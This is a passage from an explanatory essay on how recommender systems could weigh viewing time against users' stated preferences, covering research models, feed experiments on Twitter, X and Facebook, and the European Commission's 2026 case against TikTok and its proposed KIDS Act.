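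Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all these scores, including how likely each outside alternative is, should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that people will go elsewhere. A real platform would have to estimate the scores and ask users, perhaps in short surveys, how worthwhile their other activities are. The method suits services where people pick one thing to watch. It is less suited to social feeds, where people have more or less consumed a post by the time it is on the screen.

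The researchers tested the method on MovieLens, which contains 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were shown but didn't choose, so the researchers simulated those lists. They sampled films and users, treated each of 25 ratings per user as a viewing choice, and generated the recommendations the user might have seen at the time. Films outside the sample stood in for activities outside the platform. The researchers also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, which sets f to 1.

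They then treated these estimates as the true values and simulated another 50 rounds of viewing. Their recommender gave users more enrichment than one based on ratings or one based on clicks. Since the viewing choices came from their own model, the result shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes. The simulation doesn't test how well the method separates enrichment from temptation in ratings that mix the two, because with f at 1 the rating already equals the enrichment.

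Steering people towards enrichment may look paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender serves the user's own goals, and they suggest letting people choose between it and an ordinary one. That choice matters because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a machine that maximised a person's supposed values would take control away from anyone who pursued them imperfectly.

Addiction may affect both signals. A gambler who wants to quit may still enjoy a betting video and rate it highly. If the rating measures enjoyment, the method will measure high enrichment and won't discount the choice.

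### Leaving the correction to the user

Users can also discount some signals themselves by refusing things they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead users would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to start something, and their impulsive side determines how long they continue. The algorithm optimizes only for time spent, but it learns from what people refuse.

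In one of Shirali's examples, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose the calm music is worth 5 each time and the singer 4, but the singer keeps the person listening for 20 minutes and the calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximises listening time will play the singer. By refusing, the person gives up 4 now in return for 1 more each time afterwards. The sacrifice pays off only if the person's horizon, roughly the number of plays they take into account, is longer than

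value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

which here is 5 / (5 − 4) = 5 plays. If the singer were worth 4.8, the horizon would have to be 25. People who look less far ahead accept the singer every time, so the algorithm never learns that they wanted something else.

This threshold applies when enough other users are happy with the tempting option. The algorithm then starts by treating a new listener as probably like them, and occasional refusals won't change that. If enough people want calm music, they can steer the algorithm with less effort. The effort required of each listener therefore depends partly on what other users like.

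Shirali then adds a button that does nothing except cost the user a little effort. Pressing it shows that the person is serious, because someone who was happy with the singer would have no reason to bother. The person no longer has to refuse the singer outright. They can press the button and still accept just under half the time, which is enough to make the singer less profitable for the algorithm than calm music. The required horizon falls to

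[ value of better − (value of tempting · length of better / length of tempting − cost) ] / (value of better − value of tempting)

If pressing the button lowers the user's utility by 0.5, this is [5 − (4 · 10/20 − 0.5)] / 1 = 3.5 plays instead of 5. This works even if the algorithm isn't designed to improve the user's welfare, because it uses the button only to predict what will keep the person listening.

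The button helps least when the temptation is strongest. If the singer kept the person listening for 100 minutes instead of 20, the person could accept only about one time in ten without encouraging the algorithm. Even a button that cost 0.1 would then reduce the horizon only from 5 to 4.7, and one that cost 0.5 wouldn't help at all.

The model assumes that people know what each option is worth to them, look far enough ahead and control whether they start. It also assumes that the algorithm has learned how each type of user behaves, and it leaves out creators who might respond by making different content. The music player experiment partly supports the model, since people did steer their likes. But people with strong present bias have the most to gain from steering and are the least likely to do it.

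Looking further ahead won't help someone whose craving determines whether they start. For a person with an addiction, a button beside the video appears at the worst time. A setting they can change when they are calmer, like the time limits in the phone experiment, would suit them better.

### How the methods compare

Combining these methods should help compensate for their ordinary errors. A person who is ashamed of an interest may give a misleading anchor signal but still return for months. Someone who rates films to look cultured may still be honest about which notifications they want to see less often.

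The effects of addiction are harder to discount because they can mislead several methods in the same direction. A gambler who wants to quit might still linger on betting videos, never press "See less often", return every day for a year and rate the videos highly because they are exciting. Anchoring, return visits and the comparison of choices with ratings would all indicate that the gambler values the videos, but their agreement would add little evidence.

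| Method | Data | Assumption | Ordinary failure | Failure with addiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the error | Sequences of choices | People err in the ways the model describes | The mistake has another cause | Craving looks like intense pleasure |
| Anchoring | Many behaviours and one trusted button | Nobody presses the button on something they value | People press it out of shame | People in the grip of something don't press it |
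| Return visits | The timing and content of sessions | Momentary pull fades faster than value | Useful content leaves no reason to return | Craving lasts, so it counts as value |
| Choices and ratings | What people pick and how they rate it | Ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do | Ratings are hasty or meant to impress | People enjoy what they want to quit |
| User steering | Refusals and costly clicks | People look ahead and control what they start | People are too short-sighted to refuse | A cue takes away the control |

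## Trials and rules that give stated wishes more weight

Researchers and companies have tested a simpler correction with real users, asking them what they want to see and using the answers to change the ranking. The European Commission now wants TikTok to do the same and to stop using viewing time to choose videos. It has also proposed a law with a similar rule for children.

### Recommending what people would ideally choose

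In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two kinds of recommender and compared them in a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people. One aimed at people's actual preferences, and the other at what they would ideally want.

Participants clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideals, but they felt better off and thought their time was better spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, were more likely to believe that the company cared about their interests, and said they were more likely to use it again. Choosing between the two recommenders by clicks would therefore have favored the one that people valued less.

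However, most of these benefits are self-reported, so they express ideal preferences. Someone who asks for documentaries to look cultured may also report that they were time well spent. People who say they would use a service again may not do so. Australian DVD renters chose worthy films and then left them by the television. People might similarly use an ideal feed less on evenings when they are tired, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

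### Twitter's ranking and its users' own ratings

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected about 20 tweets for each. Half were the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had put at the top of the person's feed, and half were the latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which is what a feed without an algorithm would have shown. Participants said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

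Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants said that the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices for tweets overall, but not for political tweets. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted overall, but a bad guide to which political tweets they wanted.

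Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets by that person's answers. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it also seemed to contain more of what people already agreed with. This could happen if, for example, a user gives 4 out of 5 to tweets from their own side, 2 to polite tweets from the other side and 1 to rude ones. A feed of the highest-rated tweets would then lose the polite tweets from the other side along with the rude ones. The user might approve of that, but people who care about public debate may not. The researchers recommend balancing engagement with stated preferences instead of relying on either alone.

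Nobody used the re-ranked feed. It rearranged tweets that participants had already rated, while a working feed would have to predict ratings for tweets the user had not yet seen. Participants also rated the tweets right after reading them, so the ratings measure approval at that moment, not what people would endorse on reflection.

The study tested engagement as a whole, of which viewing time was only one part. In weights that Twitter published in April 2023, the predicted chance of a reply counted 27 times as much as the chance of a like. The chance that the user would watch at least half of a video counted a hundredth as much as a like, but the chance that they would stay in a conversation for two minutes counted 20 times as much. Angry tweets attract replies, so a feed that ignored time entirely could still favour them.

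### Re-ranked feeds on X

Two more recent trials changed the feeds that people used every day. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this without the platform's help. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for ten days. The extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them down for some participants and up for others.

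Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The change is small, but it took only ten days and the extension worked only in a web browser. The researchers decided which posts to move, so the trial isn't a test of stated wishes. It does provide evidence that the order of a feed affects how people feel, which the Twitter study could not establish by asking about single tweets.

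Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on some political questions shifted to the right. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people having followed conservative activists because of the algorithm and continuing to follow them after it was turned off.

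Replacing behaviour with explicit choices is difficult because past rankings influence those choices. Following an account is deliberate, and Boeker and Urman's tests suggest that on TikTok it changes a feed more than any other user action. But people can follow only accounts they have come across, and the old ranking largely determined which accounts they saw.

### What platforms have learned from surveys

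Platforms have run far larger trials than academics can, though they publish few of them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, came out of a daylong workshop on this unpublished experience. The 18 participants, who included people from seven large platforms, discussed 20 propositions to find points of agreement. The paper sets out the available public evidence for each proposition.

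There is strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. But platforms can raise retention further by adding other signals, such as measures of an item's quality and surveys that ask users about particular posts. So a company may be able to give weight to its users' answers without sacrificing growth.

A short-term drop in use can be enough to stop a change. In 2020 *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that many people saw were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook trained a model to predict the ratings and showed posts lower in the feed when the model predicted "bad". People then opened Facebook less often, and the company settled for a weaker version that didn't have this effect.

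An experiment with notifications suggests that a company may give up too early on a change that initially reduces use. Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications, and at first they visited less. Over about a year their use recovered, and they were more satisfied. A test of two or three weeks would have led to the wrong conclusion. The same could be true of a change to a feed's ranking, though this experiment tested only notifications.

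Surveys also have problems. If 5,000 people watch a video and 1% answer a question about it, the platform has 50 answers, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Most videos have smaller audiences. Self-selection is a worse problem because collecting more answers doesn't fix it. Suppose 60% of viewers were glad they watched, but 1% of the glad viewers respond, compared with 3% of those who regretted it. The survey will show that 33% were glad, however many people see the video.

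YouTube deals with the shortage of survey answers by predicting the missing ones. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, its vice-president Cristos Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict how other viewers would have answered, and tests it on ratings held back from training.

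For example, people might watch each of two videos for ten minutes on average. If 80% of viewers would give the first video four or five stars and 40% would give the second that rating, the videos are worth 8 and 4 valued minutes, assuming satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long. Viewing time still counts, but not in full when people say it was badly spent. The model can't do much for someone whose reactions are unusual, though. If most viewers of dieting videos are content with them, it will probably predict that a person with an eating disorder is too.

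Platforms can also collect stated wishes through settings and buttons. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use these controls, but that the choices of those who do fit well with surveys and measures of quality. A button press therefore deserves a lot of weight, though platforms don't always give it that. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers, found that pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11% of the unwanted recommendations that would otherwise have followed, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

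### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a person interacts with one kind of video, the more of it they get. The Commission is most concerned about sadness, isolation and body image.

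The Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess the risk that its algorithm would lead people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards don't work. The argument about viewing time is part of the second allegation. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes a press release in which the Commission says the system treats repeated watching or liking as a sign of interest, even when the videos may be triggering. The Commission argues that selecting "Not interested" may not change the feed because the algorithm "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time" over a request to see less.

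Officials added that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. A feed that adds everything into one score could easily behave like this. Suppose a press on "not interested" takes 3 points off dieting videos, and each one that the person still watches adds 0.2. After 15 videos the press has lost all its effect. At 30 seconds a video, that is less than eight minutes of watching. (The numbers are invented.)

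The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations and to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer. It also wants TikTok to make the controls easier to find and use, and to test the algorithm regularly. Investigators obtained internal documents and looked at about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because their concern was repetition. They are keeping their test methods secret to prevent platforms from designing around them, so outsiders can't yet check the central claim about viewing time.

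TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and accuses the Commission of distorting how the platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

The finding is preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

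Two other preliminary findings against TikTok this year deal mostly with different matters. The one in July concerned the safety of minors' accounts. The one in February concerned addictive design, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The first three are interface features that would make it easy to carry on or hard to stay away even if TikTok chose its videos at random. Viewing time is a ranking signal, which affects what comes next. Because the list also includes the recommender, the Commission has not entirely separated interface design from ranking. They also interact, since autoplay produces viewing time that nobody chose and the ranking system then uses it.

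### The KIDS Act proposal

Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is best known for its age limits, which would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. Other rules would protect everyone under 18, including one about ranking signals.

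Accounts of that rule differ. Martin reports that platforms could not rely "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. On a literal reading, a feed could comply by giving 1% of its weight to something else. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes Article 10 as much stricter. Recommenders would have to give "primary weight" to users' stated preferences and, by default, switch off recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour. Platforms would also have to measure how the system affects quality, safety and mental health.

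The words "by default" matter a good deal, because if a 16-year-old could turn behavioural recommendations back on with one tap, a platform would have every reason to keep suggesting it. The rule's reach also depends on age checks. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties would apply to any user whom the platform had not established to be over 18. A separate article covers autoplay, endless feeds and similar features.

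The idea has a partial precedent in the guidelines on protecting minors that the European Commission issued in July 2025 under the Digital Services Act. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) noted that these were the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit user input. The guidelines are advisory, but the KIDS Act would make some of them binding. KGI would go further and have platforms rank by "long-term user value", which it defines by people's deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences. This is close to reflective endorsement and would be just as hard for a platform to measure.

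The KIDS Act is still a proposal and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Parliament may well want a strong version, since its members had already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors. By 1 December the Commission had also proposed a Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

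### Dropping viewing time or reducing its weight

None of these trials removed viewing time without changing the rest of the feed, so the published experiments haven't tested the Commission's most specific demand. The closest evidence for it comes from people with eating disorders, who were shown far more dieting videos than other users but liked them only slightly more often. If viewing time caused much of that gap, removing viewing time should help them.

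Removing every behavioural signal would be a much larger step, and a trial by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gives some idea of the result. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though they saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. A chronological feed also ignores most stated wishes, so the trial suggests a risk in removing ranking without a good replacement, but it did not test feeds that people steer themselves.

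Giving viewing time less weight may be enough for many users. In the ranking formula described earlier, with a weight of 4 per minute of viewing, a crash video that the user would watch for half a minute ranked above a friend's holiday photos. Any weight below about 2.7 puts the photos first. But for someone who would watch the crash for two minutes, the weight must be below about 0.6, if nothing else changes. A single lower weight for everyone would therefore work least well for the people most drawn to such videos.

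A better rule for them would keep refusals out of the sum. If a person presses "not interested" on dieting videos, the feed could limit how many it shows until that person lifts the limit, no matter how long they look at the ones it still shows. This would directly address the Commission's complaint about the button. It would not help people who never press the button, and the man who is ashamed of enjoying knitting videos would lose them, though he could change his mind if the platform told him about the limit and made it easy to undo.

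Dropping viewing time could also achieve less than it seems to, because TikTok records other signals, such as completion and replays, that carry much of the same information. A ban on viewing time alone would be easy to get around. A ban on all these signals would give likes, comments and shares more influence, and the Twitter study gives little reason to trust those on politics.

For adults, the evidence supports giving viewing time less weight, checking it against survey answers and letting explicit refusals override it. It doesn't yet support a general ban, because long viewing can still be a sign that people value something. The case for ignoring viewing time is stronger for children, and for subjects where repetition itself may do harm. Hundreds of videos about self-harm may hurt a child far more than a duller feed would. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes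 Lead to Real Social Media*, cites research by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in under an hour. Dittmer wants feeds built on expressly signalled preferences to be the default for everybody. That is a reasonable goal for adults, but these trials don't show how well such feeds would serve them.

A platform could find out by giving some users the present feed, others a feed with less weight on viewing time, and others a feed with none. It could then ask all of them over several months whether they were glad of what they saw. TikTok has run experiments on this scale. According to an internal review described by Martin, it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. That group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in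 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from the review whether the changes would have saved him. Any new trial should still exclude children and people known to be at risk, and stop early if one of the feeds appears to be doing harm.
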